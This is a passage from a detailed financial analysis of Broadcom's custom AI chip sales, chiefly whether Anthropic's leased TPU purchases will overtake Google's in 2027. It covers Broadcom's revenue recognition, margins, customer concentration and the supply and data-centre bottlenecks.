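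Broadcom's shares fell further, to about $294, in the first week of November and recovered to $347 by the 13th. In early December they were back at $327. These moves came after the October deal, so they can't have affected its terms. The cap on the interest rate also means the banks would bear much of the cost if lenders became more cautious.

Later financings have no such protection. If Broadcom arranges another SPV for Anthropic's 2027 hardware, lenders can ask for a higher interest rate, a larger guarantee or both. Anthropic would probably pay the extra interest through its rent, and Broadcom would bear the larger guarantee. A weak stock market could also reduce what Anthropic raises from its listing, leaving more of the hardware for lenders to finance.

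Broadcom's ability to honour its guarantees depends much more on its profits than on its share price. It made a profit of $13.1 billion in the quarter that ended in August, more than three times as much as a year earlier. Lenders in the next deal will have to judge whether those profits would hold up if Anthropic, by then perhaps Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer, could no longer pay.

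## How the sales appear in Broadcom's accounts

Broadcom's accounts do not identify its largest customer. They give percentages for the biggest buyers without naming them, and hardware for Anthropic can pass through several other companies before reaching it. The accounts are more useful for working out how growth in XPU sales affects Broadcom's profit.

### Direct customers and end customers

A direct customer is a company that Broadcom invoices, and an end customer is the company that uses the product. For a TPU these can easily be different companies, because a distributor may buy the chip and pass it to a rack builder before it reaches Google or Anthropic.

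Broadcom gave the following shares of revenue in its report for the quarter that ended on 3 May 2026. The dollar amounts are those shares multiplied by total revenue.

| | Quarter to 4 May 2025 | Quarter to 3 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One distributor | 29%, or $4.4 billion | 42%, or $9.3 billion |
| Top five end customers together | 40%, or $6.0 billion | about 45%, or $10.0 billion |

The two rows overlap, so adding 42% and 45% would count some sales twice. When the distributor buys a chip that one of the top five will use, the sale counts in both rows.

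The distributor probably handles a large share of the XPUs. Its purchases grew by about $5.0 billion in a year, equal to three-quarters of the growth in Broadcom's chip sales, and that growth came mainly from AI.

The end-customer figure is partly an estimate, since Broadcom can't always tell where a distributor's goods end up. It also puts only wide limits on any one company's purchases. The largest end customer must have accounted for at least $2.0 billion of revenue (9% of the total, or a fifth of the 45%) and less than $10.0 billion. Some of the five may not buy XPUs, because Broadcom also has large customers for its wireless chips.

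Broadcom filed its next quarterly report on 10 September, according to Equibles. AI chips grew from 49% of revenue in the spring to 56% in the summer, so the May percentages probably understate how much Broadcom now relies on its biggest buyers.

The breakdown by region doesn't help identify sales to Anthropic either, because Broadcom assigns sales mainly to the place where a distributor or manufacturer takes delivery. In the spring quarter it reported product sales, excluding software licences, of $13.8 billion in Asia Pacific and $0.7 billion in the Americas. Yet Anthropic expects the vast majority of its new capacity to be in the United States.

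### What Broadcom counts, and when

Broadcom records revenue when control of a product passes to the buyer. For most of its products, that happens in Penang, Malaysia, long before a data centre starts using the chips. When the buyer is a distributor, Broadcom records the revenue without waiting for the distributor to resell the product.

The first financing deal for Anthropic adds a step. In the same report, Broadcom disclosed that on 8 June it arranged for an investor to take over agreements to buy AI racks and the leases to the customer that would use them. Broadcom had apparently planned to buy the finished racks itself and rent them out. The new arrangement would fit Tan's remark in June that Broadcom sells only chips. Broadcom could sell TPUs to the companies that build the racks, and they would sell the racks to the investor's SPV.

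Broadcom called the other party an "investor partner" and the company leasing the racks a "customer". This suggests Broadcom treats Anthropic as the end customer even when a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) owns the hardware.

| Route to Anthropic | Direct customer | End customer | When Broadcom records revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips go through a distributor or rack builder to an SPV | Distributor or rack builder | Anthropic | When it hands over the chips |
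| Broadcom sells straight to an SPV | SPV | Anthropic | When it hands over the hardware |
| Broadcom owns the racks and leases them out | Anthropic | Anthropic | Over the lease, or at the start if the lease amounts to a sale |
| Google buys the chips and rents them out through its cloud | Google or a distributor | Google | When it hands over the chips |

The third route could change how customers rank by revenue. US accounting rules treat a long lease as a sale if the customer gets most of the equipment's value. Under any other lease, the owner records the rent as it is earned.

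If Anthropic starts using a gigawatt of chips halfway through the fiscal year, the revenue Broadcom records that year depends on how the deal is structured. If Broadcom sells the chips to an outside buyer, it records about $11.5 billion, based on its own outlook. If it owns the racks and rents them out under an ordinary lease at roughly $7 billion a year, it records half a year's rent, or $3.5 billion. If the lease counts as a sale, it records the value of the whole rack, which might come to $30 billion per gigawatt.

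On those figures, ordinary leases for all 5 gigawatts planned for 2027 would bring in $17.5 billion, less than the $21 billion estimated earlier for Google, which would have half as many new chips. But Broadcom is unlikely to keep all the leases. Thuener said in September that outside investors would fund the hardware instead of Broadcom financing it directly, according to Statementdog's transcript.

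There is no sign so far that Broadcom is recording sales long before it gets the money. Customers owed it $13.7 billion on 2 August, as its results release shows, or about six weeks of revenue. That was much the same as in May. (Broadcom also sells some unpaid invoices to banks, which lowers the figure.)

### What could confirm the change of rank

Tan has been the main source on Broadcom's customers, and he might say on 9 December whether Anthropic was the largest custom-chip customer in the latest quarter. A result for all of fiscal 2027 will not be available until about December 2027.

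The annual report follows soon after the results. Broadcom filed the last two on 18 December 2025 and 20 December 2024, according to Equibles' *AVGO · Broadcom Inc. · Documents* (2026). The report for fiscal 2027 will give new concentration figures, but they may not show whether Anthropic has overtaken Google. If software and non-AI chips keep selling at the pace Broadcom expected for the autumn, total revenue that year will be about $167 billion. Anthropic's estimated $42 billion of XPUs would be 25% of that and Google's $21 billion would be 13%, but the top five customers' combined share would be the same if the two companies' figures were reversed.

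US rules require companies to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of revenue, though they don't have to name it. If a new, unnamed direct customer appeared in Broadcom's accounts at that level, it could well be an SPV buying for Anthropic. An increase in the distributor's share would show only that more chips had gone through the distributor.

Once Anthropic is listed, it will have to publish regular accounts. These should show how much leased equipment it has started using, and perhaps how much of it comes from Broadcom. Those amounts will include other companies' equipment, and Anthropic will probably record a lease only when the machines are available to use, months after Broadcom has recorded the chip sales. The accounts also won't show what Google bought. Short of a statement from Tan, the best evidence that Anthropic had overtaken Google would be a large rise in Anthropic's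 Broadcom leases and a new direct customer in Broadcom's annual report.

### The $164.6 billion of remaining performance obligations

Remaining performance obligations are sales that customers have firmly committed to but that Broadcom has not yet recorded as revenue. They were about $164.6 billion on 3 May 2026. OpenCapital's *Revenue Related to Remaining Performance Obligations* lists them at $27.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so they grew about sixfold in less than a year.

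Broadcom said the total included a long-term contract for custom AI accelerators signed between February and May, but it didn't name the customer or give the contract's value. The contract could be Anthropic's April agreement or a partnership with Meta that Tan also dated to April, according to MarketBeat's transcript. Google's long-term agreement for future TPUs is perhaps the best candidate, because Anthropic's commitment to Broadcom consists largely of leases, and companies normally report rent from leases separately from these obligations.

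The total also leaves out a lot of business, because Broadcom excludes contracts that originally ran for a year or less and those that customers can cancel at will, even though they rarely do. Broadcom expected to record about 30% of the $164.6 billion, or $49 billion, as revenue over the following twelve months. But its revenue was $29.6 billion in the next quarter and it forecast $34.8 billion for the one after that, making $64 billion in six months.

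Another reason the figure can't confirm the forecast about Anthropic is that it combines software with chips and doesn't separate customers. Broadcom also warns that the figure is "not indicative of revenue for future periods". The figure does show that Broadcom has very large firm orders that run beyond the next year. About $115 billion of the May total was for revenue after spring 2027.

### Why more XPU sales lower the gross margin

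Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying for the goods sold. Operating margin is the share left after also paying for research, sales and administration. The table uses Broadcom's preferred versions, which leave out the cost of employees' share awards and of writing down assets from past acquisitions.

| | Aug 2025 quarter | May 2026 quarter | Aug 2026 quarter | Forecast for the next quarter |
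|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 78.4% | 77.1% | 75.0% | about 73% |
| Operating expenses, share of revenue | 12.8% | 9.8% | 7.1% | about 7% |
| Operating margin | 65.5% | 67.3% | 67.9% | about 66% |

With those costs included, the gross margin in the August 2026 quarter was 69% and the operating margin 54%.

Thuener first told analysts that the chip division's gross margin was about 76%, then corrected it to 67% later on the call. The corrected figure is consistent with the 94% gross margin for software and the reported 75% for the whole company. With 76% for chips, the company's margin would have been 81%.

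Software's share of revenue fell from 32% in the spring to 30% in the summer, which by itself lowered the company's gross margin by about 0.7 points. The chip division's own margin had a larger effect, falling from 69.5% to 67% as AI products grew from about 72% to 80% of the division's sales. The forecast gross margin of 73% for the whole company implies about 66% for chips.

Thuener blamed the growing share of XPUs and the growing amount of memory in each one. At the 15–20% markup Counterpoint Research estimated, Broadcom's gross margin on the memory it resells is only 13–17%.

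In an example with invented prices, Broadcom sells its own part of an XPU for $6,000, of which $4,500 is gross profit. It also buys $2,000 of memory and charges $2,400 for it. Its total revenue is $8,400 and its gross profit is $4,900, a margin of 58%. The next version has 50% more memory, the same increase as from Ironwood to the v8i. Broadcom now buys $3,000 of memory and charges $3,600 for it. Its gross profit rises to $5,100, but its margin falls to 53%.

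Broadcom's gross margin can therefore fall while its profit on each chip rises. Selling complete racks would lower the margin further, because Broadcom would also be reselling other companies' cables and cabinets. If customers bought the memory themselves, as Google does for the v8t, the margin would rise, but Broadcom would lose the profit from its markup on the memory.

### Tan's answer, and its limits

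When a Bank of America analyst asked about margins in 2027 and 2028, Tan told him to "stop focusing on gross margin" and look at operating margin. He said revenue was growing much faster than operating expenses, so Broadcom expected to maintain its operating margin even as the product mix lowered its gross margin.

Results from the past year support his view. Revenue grew 86% while operating expenses grew less than 3%, so expenses fell by 5.7 percentage points as a share of revenue. That more than offset the 3.4-point drop in gross margin.

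But operating expenses are already down to 7% of revenue, so there isn't much left to cut. In the forecast for the next quarter they stay at about 7%, so operating margin falls by as much as gross margin. From here on, Tan's promise depends mostly on how profitable the chips are.

The next table assumes that Broadcom meets its AI outlook and that revenue from software and non-AI chips stays at the level it forecast for the autumn. It also assumes that operating expenses rise from $8.4 billion a year now to $10 billion in fiscal 2027 and $12 billion in fiscal 2028.

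| Chip division's gross margin | Operating margin, fiscal 2027 | Operating margin, fiscal 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 66%, as implied for the autumn | 66% | 65% |
| 60% | 61% | 60% |

Tan also said Broadcom was on course to earn more than $30 a share in fiscal 2028. With the current number of shares, tax rate and interest costs, that would require an operating margin of at least 63% on the same revenue. He therefore seems to be counting on chip margins of about 64% or better. Even in the 60% row, operating profit would reach $102 billion in fiscal 2027, up from about $80 billion a year at the summer's pace, though this is less than Tan has led shareholders to expect.

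### Relying on six buyers

Tan joked that, with so many supply problems to solve, "I'm so glad we have only six customers to deal with." Having fewer customers simplifies planning but makes each one harder to replace. The six XPU customers provided about 41% of Broadcom's revenue in the summer through XPUs alone. If the outlook is right and XPUs keep their share of AI sales, that figure would rise to about half in fiscal 2027 and 60% in fiscal 2028.

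Broadcom warns investors that losing any of its top five end customers, or a sharp fall in orders from one of them, could seriously harm the business. Buyers of this size can also push for lower prices, which would reduce the chip margins that Tan's answer depends on.

By 3 May, Broadcom had committed to buy $128.1 billion of goods and services, mainly inventory, with $55.2 billion due in fiscal 2027 and $72.9 billion in fiscal 2028. The total includes only binding contracts and excludes any that Broadcom could cancel without a penalty. These commitments support Tan's statement that he has secured supplies for both years. However, if a customer as large as Anthropic cut its orders, Broadcom would still have to pay its suppliers while it looked for another buyer.

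## Why Google falls behind while buying more

Google can lose first place among Broadcom's custom-chip customers without buying less, and Tan expects it to buy more. He said in September that Broadcom would deliver another 10 gigawatts to Anthropic in 2028 "even as we expect Google to grow for us", according to Statementdog's transcript. He was talking about 2028 and 2029 and didn't say whether Google would buy more in 2027 than in 2026. It probably will, since Google says it can't get enough supply. But a customer short of supply would normally buy all it could, which makes Google's lower rank harder to explain.

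### The two agreements of April 2026

On 6 April, Broadcom disclosed two agreements with Google in the same filing that covered Anthropic's 3.5 gigawatts. Under the Long Term Agreement, Broadcom will develop and supply future generations of Google's custom TPUs. Under the Supply Assurance Agreement, it will supply networking and other components for Google's next-generation AI racks "through up to 2031". As Broadcom worded it, the 2031 date seems to apply only to the rack components, which would leave the TPU agreement with no published end date.

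Broadcom gave no volumes, prices or minimum purchases. TMTPost describes the TPU agreement as non-exclusive, which fits, since MediaTek was already working with Google on the v8t. The rack components could be worth a lot to Broadcom without raising Google's rank, because Tan was ranking XPU customers and Broadcom counts networking separately.

In September, Tan said Broadcom planned to deliver "multi-tens of billions of dollars of TPUs annually" to Google over the next several years. Taken literally, that means at least $20 billion a year, close to HSBC's estimate of what Google's TPUs already bring in. Google's purchases could stay flat or double and still fit that description. Tan was describing Broadcom's plans, and he didn't say that Google had to buy any particular amount.

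### Google is growing more slowly than Broadcom

If HSBC's $22 billion estimate for fiscal 2026 is about right, Google would have to nearly double its purchases in fiscal 2027 to match the $42 billion estimated earlier for Anthropic. In the spring, Mizuho analysts also expected Broadcom's AI revenue from Anthropic to reach $42 billion in 2027, up from $21 billion in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports.

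Anthropic is also starting from much less hardware. Google has been filling data centres with TPUs for about ten years, while Anthropic has had machines from Broadcom for about a year at most. Tan's ranking compares what customers buy in a year, not what they already have. Google could therefore come second in 2027 and still run far more TPUs than Anthropic.

Anthropic's growth is only part of the explanation. Broadcom expects its AI revenue to double in fiscal 2027, so Google would have to double its purchases to keep its share. If Google buys half as much as Anthropic, its purchases are growing much more slowly than those of Broadcom's customers as a group.

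### MediaTek, and perhaps Marvell

Google now buys some of its TPUs through MediaTek, mainly to save money. JPMorgan found MediaTek's approach 40–50% cheaper than Broadcom's, according to TMTPost. Under this approach, called customer-owned tooling, Google designs the main die, buys the memory and secures manufacturing capacity from TSMC. MediaTek does the more standard engineering and manages the packaging. Using MediaTek also lets Google bargain harder with Broadcom over the chips it still buys there.

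Broadcom's main defence is its SerDes circuits. It refuses to license its best version for chips that it doesn't take into production itself, so MediaTek has to use its own, which runs at 224 gigabits per second against 400 for Broadcom's. Google therefore has to accept slower links in exchange for MediaTek's lower price.

TMTPost mixes up the two new TPUs, but its comments on cost and links probably still apply, because the MediaTek chip it describes has one compute die and six stacks of memory, which matches the v8t. Its prediction that MediaTek will take over inference chips while Broadcom keeps training chips is less useful, because it depends on the mix-up.

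Google has also reportedly discussed two chips with Marvell, an American chip designer that has already worked with it on a general-purpose processor. One is a memory processor and the other is a TPU for inference. If Google goes ahead with the TPU, Marvell would compete with Broadcom, which now sells that kind of chip to both Google and Anthropic.

Google probably chose MediaTek before Anthropic became an important Broadcom customer. Judging by Amazon's Trainium 3 chip, TMTPost estimates that a company chooses its design partner about 18 months before launch. Google announced the v8t in April 2026, so it would have made the choice around October 2024. Anthropic placed its first order with Broadcom in mid-2025. With the same lead time, Google can't quickly move work back to Broadcom if MediaTek runs late.

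MediaTek may well have run late. Tan has an interest in pointing out that Broadcom's v8i shipped before the v8t despite starting later, but TMTPost had already reported in July that MediaTek had postponed its TPU several times. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, promoted both chips in October without saying which shipped first. Neither Google nor MediaTek seems to have publicly disputed Tan's account.

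MediaTek probably accounts for only part of the gap in 2027. If Google takes 2.5 gigawatts from Broadcom that year and Anthropic takes 5, Google would need another 2.5 gigawatts from MediaTek for its total to match Anthropic's. That is a lot for the first full year of a chip that has probably been delayed. MediaTek could account for more of the gap in later years if Google gives it the next generation too.

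### What is Google short of?

On the September call, Arya, the Bank of America analyst, asked Tan about Google, "So why aren't they taking more?" He then asked how freely Anthropic and OpenAI could choose their chips when other companies controlled their data centres and funding.

Tan answered only the second question. He said Broadcom was arranging financing for just two of its six XPU customers, because the other four could pay for themselves. He compared Anthropic and OpenAI to two geniuses in Outer Mongolia who needed help getting to college, and said both would eventually run their own data centres. Thuener then answered Arya's question about gross margin, and the call moved on to the next analyst.

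Tan's reply helps rule out one explanation, that Google lacks the money. Its parent company, Alphabet, made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet's quarterly filing also listed $1.08 trillion of commitments stretching past 2031, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

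Google could be short of chips. Tan said the supplies that mattered were advanced wafers, memory and substrates (the base layers that chips are mounted on). If Google wants more TPUs and Broadcom can't make them, Broadcom is dividing up a limited supply and giving about twice as much to Anthropic. It may have little choice, because it has signed a contract with Anthropic and guaranteed part of Anthropic's leases.

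Or Google could be short of buildings and electricity. Tan worried whether customers could install their chips on time, and more TPUs wouldn't help Google if it had nowhere to run them. Anthropic would then have an advantage because it uses sites that other companies have built.

The two shortages could easily occur together. If the v8t is late, for example, Google's finished data centres might lack MediaTek's chips while Broadcom has already promised its own output to others. Google's recent sales of TPUs are some evidence that chip supply isn't its only problem.

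### Selling TPUs to outsiders

Until recently, customers could use TPUs only by renting them from Google Cloud. Kurian told investors in October that Google now sells complete TPU systems for customers to install in their own data centres (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). The systems include networking and software as well as the chips. Google is also making them available through other providers, and recently announced deals with Oracle and the AI infrastructure company Crux AI.

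Kurian said Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers, including AI labs and financial companies. He has also said the TPU business is more than twice as large as the chip business of the next-biggest cloud company making its own chips, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

These sales are already affecting Google's results. Google Cloud's revenue grew 82% in the second quarter (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) and 103%, to $30.7 billion, in the third. Kurian called TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to the growth, though he said growth without them was also very strong.

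Google would have little reason to sell its chips to others if it were short only of chips. Selling makes more sense if Google lacks electricity and space, because the buyers supply both. Kurian gave a different reason, that Google could reach more customers by selling. He may be right, and Google may be accepting a worse shortage of its own to win customers from Nvidia while demand is high.

When Google sells outsiders a system containing a Broadcom-made TPU, it normally has to buy the chip first, so the chip counts towards Google's purchases. These sales therefore help Google's rank at Broadcom, while sales to Anthropic hurt it.

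### Chips that Google might have bought for Anthropic

Google would still comfortably be Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer if it bought all of Anthropic's TPUs and rented them out through its cloud. It would buy about 7.5 gigawatts of TPUs from Broadcom in 2027 (2.5 for itself and 5 for Anthropic), and Anthropic wouldn't count as a Broadcom customer.

But Google would probably not have bought all 5 gigawatts. At June's price of about $35 billion per gigawatt, the hardware would cost $175 billion, more than Alphabet's operating profit, which is running at $162 billion a year. Google would also have had to find the electricity and buildings. Much of Anthropic's hardware from Broadcom is therefore likely to be capacity that Google would not otherwise have provided.

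Anthropic's cloud contract with Google also suggests this. The two companies signed it in March 2026, weeks before the Broadcom agreement, and kept expanding it until October, according to Sean. Anthropic's minimum commitment of $121.3 billion runs until July 2033, which Sean calculates is about $16.5 billion a year, or roughly 13% of Google Cloud's annualized third-quarter revenue.

That would rent at most 2.4 gigawatts, and probably less, since Anthropic appears to pay $7 billion a year per gigawatt for leased hardware alone. Google itself has to buy the chips for this capacity.

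Google's purchases on Anthropic's behalf could also grow. The contract provides for additional TPU computing from 2028 to 2031, at an estimated cost of $125–150 billion, or $31–38 billion a year. Anthropic left this out of its table of obligations. Google may be planning its 2028 purchases with this in mind, and 2028 is the first year in which Tan clearly expects Google's purchases to grow. However, Google could buy some of those chips through MediaTek, which would leave Broadcom with less of the growth.

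### Designer, landlord, shareholder and rival

Google has several interests in Anthropic's success and at least one in its failure. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Google owns 13.4% of the company, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google paid about $33 billion for the stake, which carries no voting rights and was worth about $147 billion at the offer price of $83 a share.

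About $10 billion of that was for shares Google bought in the listing. Google had previously offered Anthropic another $20 billion in conditional financing, and the share purchase reduced that offer to $10 billion, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Google can link its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the contracts it published, according to Rijo. The funding therefore gives Google some influence that its shares don't. Broadcom also bought Anthropic shares, but only about $1 billion worth, so it depends far more on Anthropic as a customer than as an investment.

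| Google's position | Scale | Effect when Anthropic gets more TPUs through Broadcom |
|---|---|---|
| Designer of the chips | Terms not published | Probably earns something on each chip |
| Cloud supplier | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | May lose rent |
| Shareholder | 13.4% of Anthropic | Gains if the chips make Anthropic more valuable |
| Reseller of Claude | Keeps a fee on sales through its cloud | Gains if Anthropic can serve more customers |
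| Rival | Gemini app has 1 billion users | Faces a stronger competitor |

The fees from reselling could be substantial. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $14.6 billion, though Google's share isn't public. Anthropic warns investors that these arrangements also let the cloud companies see its prices and commercial terms.

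Anthropic also warns that its cloud suppliers may prioritize their own computing needs or those of other customers. Getting TPUs through Broadcom gives Anthropic some protection, because Google can't take back machines that Anthropic leases from someone else. But Google still designs the chips, and Anthropic would need years to replace them with its own design.

### What Google gains and gives up

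Google's shareholding is not enough by itself to make up for lost rent. Suppose Google could rent out a gigawatt of TPUs for $10 billion a year, an invented figure somewhat above what Anthropic appears to pay for leased hardware. At Google Cloud's overall operating margin of 36%, Google would make a profit of $3.6 billion. If the chips go to Anthropic through Broadcom instead, Google's stake entitles it to 13.4% of Anthropic's profit from them. Anthropic would have to make a profit of about $27 billion a year on that gigawatt for Google's share to reach $3.6 billion, and Tan estimates the revenue from a gigawatt at only $30 billion.

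Other income would narrow the difference, including Google's fee when customers buy Claude through its cloud and any payment for its chip design. Google also avoids spending around $35 billion on the hardware.

If Google has nowhere to install the chips, however, it gives up no rent, and its share of Anthropic's extra profit is all gain, apart from the help it gives a competitor. Larger orders also spread the cost of designing each generation over more chips. This may be the main reason Google agreed to let Broadcom supply Anthropic.

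When chips are scarce, a TPU that goes to Anthropic is one that Google can't rent out or use to train and run Gemini. The TPU helps Claude instead, so Google could lose Gemini customers to Claude. Google's shares in Anthropic would offset only part of that loss.

Google has so far kept first access to the newest chip, the v8i. Broadcom was already shipping it to Google in the summer of 2026 but doesn't expect Anthropic to deploy its own v8i machines until 2027. Google can therefore use the v8i for Gemini several months before Anthropic has it in large numbers for Claude, unless Google Cloud rents some to Anthropic sooner.

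## What could delay or reduce Anthropic's purchases

Anthropic could take fewer than the 5 gigawatts of TPUs that Broadcom expects in 2027 if parts, buildings or electricity are late, or if it runs more of its work on other chips. Delays are the bigger risk in 2027, because Anthropic has probably signed leases for most of that year's capacity. It has far more freedom over the 10 gigawatts planned for 2028.

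### How a chip can ship and stand idle

Broadcom delivers most of its products in Malaysia, far from any American data centre. Other companies then mount the TPUs on boards and build the racks, which also need server memory, power supplies and cables. The racks need a building with cooling and enough electricity, and technicians have to connect and test them. If any of these is missing, the rest can be delayed.

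At June's price, a gigawatt of hardware costs about $35 billion, or $7 billion a year over a five-year lease. If it sits idle for three months for lack of electricity, about $1.75 billion of that is wasted.

Anthropic could become Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer even if data centres are finished late, because Broadcom normally records revenue before the chips reach a data centre. But if some of those chips were still in storage, Anthropic would have less reason to accept the next delivery on time. Broadcom warns investors that large chip customers sometimes delay orders, and that the timing of their deployments can make its AI sales more volatile.

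A shortage changes the ranking only if it affects Anthropic more than Google. Several of the shortages that Tan described would probably affect both.

| Bottleneck | Who has to secure it | Likely effect on Anthropic's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Land, power and buildings | Anthropic and its data-centre partners | Could lower it, since Anthropic needs many new sites at once |
| Advanced wafers | Broadcom | Small, because Google buys the same chip |
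| Substrates | Broadcom | Small, for the same reason |
| HBM | Broadcom | Small, for the same reason |
| Server memory | The customer or its rack builder | Could lower it if Google has better supplies |

### Land, power and buildings

According to Statementdog's transcript, Tan told analysts that land, power and buildings were more than a big concern, because they determine when capacity can be used.

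Outsiders have identified TPU sites totalling only about a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* counts five Fluidstack data centres in the same build-out as the first gigawatt or so of leased TPUs. These are probably the sites that Augment places in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Anthropic's first dedicated facility began operating in 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub. Thuener said in September that deployment of the first gigawatt was under way but didn't say when it would finish.

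If the five sites share that gigawatt equally, each has about 200 megawatts. Anthropic would need 25 more sites of that size for the next 5 gigawatts, or about two a month in 2027. Larger campuses would reduce the number of sites but not the amount of electricity and cooling equipment needed.

Anthropic has probably signed for more space than this. If the $321.4 billion of leases that had not started by 30 June includes all $161.2 billion of its Broadcom leases, about $160 billion is left for buildings and everything else. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, puts the rent for a building with power but no computers at about $2 million per megawatt a year, or $40 billion per gigawatt over 20 years. At that rate, $160 billion would rent at most 4 gigawatts. The same sum would cover more gigawatts if the leases were shorter, and Anthropic signed about $245 billion of further commitments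 after June. It could have enough space for all 5 gigawatts, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

The buildings also need separate financing. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt for the first build-out, of which about $35 billion paid for TPUs, leaving roughly $15 billion for the five sites. At the same rate, buildings for another 5 gigawatts would cost $75 billion. The $63 billion that banks and Blackstone arranged in October covers only hardware.

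Anthropic has accepted demanding terms to get electricity. Some of its power and data-centre contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. Some planned sites will burn natural gas to generate their own power, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel at an uncapped price. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-centre operator's contract to buy power. These commitments help developers borrow and start building, but they don't speed up late transformer deliveries.

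Microsoft, another of Anthropic's suppliers, told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned, Sean reports. Companies building TPU sites need much the same electrical equipment and construction workers as those building GPU sites.

### Wafers, substrates and memory

A shortage of advanced wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC makes the processors, would leave Google and Anthropic competing for the same v8i chips. Tan named wafers first among the parts that limit supply.

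Substrates, the base layers under the chips, are also scarce. Broadcom and its partners are building a plant in Singapore to make them. Tan said the plant would start in fiscal 2027 and deal with "a key part of our supply bottlenecks". Charlie Kawwas, who runs Broadcom's chip division, said production would begin soon.

The plant may arrive too late to help much with the 2027 forecast. Fiscal 2027 runs until the end of October 2027, and new factories usually take time to reach full output. When Blayne Curtis, a Jefferies analyst, asked whether any XPU customer had decided to use the Singapore capacity, Tan gave the start date but didn't name a customer.

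Anthropic's need for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will grow faster than its number of chips, because each v8i has 50% more HBM than an Ironwood. If the two chips draw the same power, Anthropic's 5 gigawatts in 2027 will need 7.5 times as much HBM as its gigawatt in 2026. If the v8i draws 50% more power, each gigawatt will support fewer chips, and Anthropic will need five times as much HBM. Either increase would be large for an industry with three main suppliers.

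The servers that control the TPUs also need ordinary memory. Broadcom doesn't necessarily supply it, so customers may have to secure it themselves. CRN reports that Broadcom doesn't supply memory to customers, but that can't be true of the HBM inside its XPUs. The same manufacturers make both kinds of memory, so switching a factory to HBM can worsen the shortage of server memory.

Lasers could be another bottleneck. The v8i depends on optical links, in which lasers send data through fibres, to join groups of chips into a pod. Tan said demand for lasers was quickly outgrowing the industry's supply. Broadcom makes lasers itself and is more than tripling its capacity in a year, according to Kawwas. It expected to spend $1.4 billion on plant and equipment in the autumn quarter, partly on lasers and substrates, up from $532 million in the summer.

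Tan said any of these parts could become the bottleneck at different times. More substrates would therefore help only until Broadcom ran short of another part.

### How much supply Broadcom has secured

Broadcom's purchase commitments support Tan's statement fairly well that the company has secured enough supply for its revenue outlooks. The table compares these commitments with the estimated cost of the chips Broadcom expects to sell, assuming non-AI chip sales stay at about $17 billion a year.

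| | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue from all chips | $132 billion | $247 billion |
| Cost of those chips at a 66% gross margin | $45 billion | $84 billion |
| Cost at a 60% gross margin | $53 billion | $99 billion |
| Binding purchase commitments in May 2026 | $55.2 billion | $72.9 billion |

The commitments are large enough to cover all of the estimated cost for fiscal 2027 and 74% to 87% of it for fiscal 2028. Broadcom had made them four months before it published the higher outlook. It may have had more supply on order, because the figures leave out short-term and cancellable contracts.

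The comparison is rough because Broadcom will use some of what it buys in fiscal 2027 for chips it sells the next year. The totals also don't show the mix of parts. Broadcom could have plenty of wafers on order and still ship fewer chips for lack of substrates. But it is unlikely to have signed binding contracts of this size unless it expected its customers to take the chips.

For 2027, then, the supply of chips looks safer than the supply of places to put them.

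### Anthropic's other suppliers

Anthropic runs its models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Its own software assigns work to the different chips, and Anthropic says the software took years of investment to build, according to Forlini. Most AI developers would find it hard to move a large model between different kinds of chips. Anthropic can do it more easily, which gives it bargaining power with every supplier, as The Next Web (2026) points out.

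By November it had signed $895.4 billion of commitments for computing and infrastructure, Rijo reports. The table lists the largest suppliers, along with AMD.

| Supplier | Chips | Size | Dates | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPUs | $161.2 billion of leases | Mostly five-year terms | No general right to cancel disclosed |
| Google Cloud | TPUs, perhaps some GPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Must pay the minimum even if it uses less |
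| Amazon | Mainly Trainium | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaks the contract, or for blocks of capacity it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | 90 days' notice, at least in the original contract |
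| AMD | MI450 GPUs | Up to 2 gigawatts | From 2027 | Terms not published |

Amazon is the most established alternative. When Anthropic announced its large TPU agreement in April, it said Amazon was still its main cloud provider and training partner. Augment puts the Amazon deal at up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium, nominally as large as Broadcom's plan for 2027, but the deal's guaranteed minimum averages only $11 billion a year. If a gigawatt of Trainium rents for about $7 billion a year, as a gigawatt of TPU hardware does, that minimum covers at most 1.6 gigawatts. The rest is probably capacity that Anthropic can choose to take later.

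Anthropic gets Nvidia chips through several companies. Its SpaceX deals average about $33 billion a year if it uses them in full. 22V Research says recent deals for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems cost about $16 million per megawatt a year. At that price, the SpaceX deals would provide about 2 gigawatts and the Microsoft deal's minimum would provide about 0.4 gigawatts. Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out* reports that Anthropic has also ordered Vera Rubin systems through Nscale, and describes the AMD agreement.

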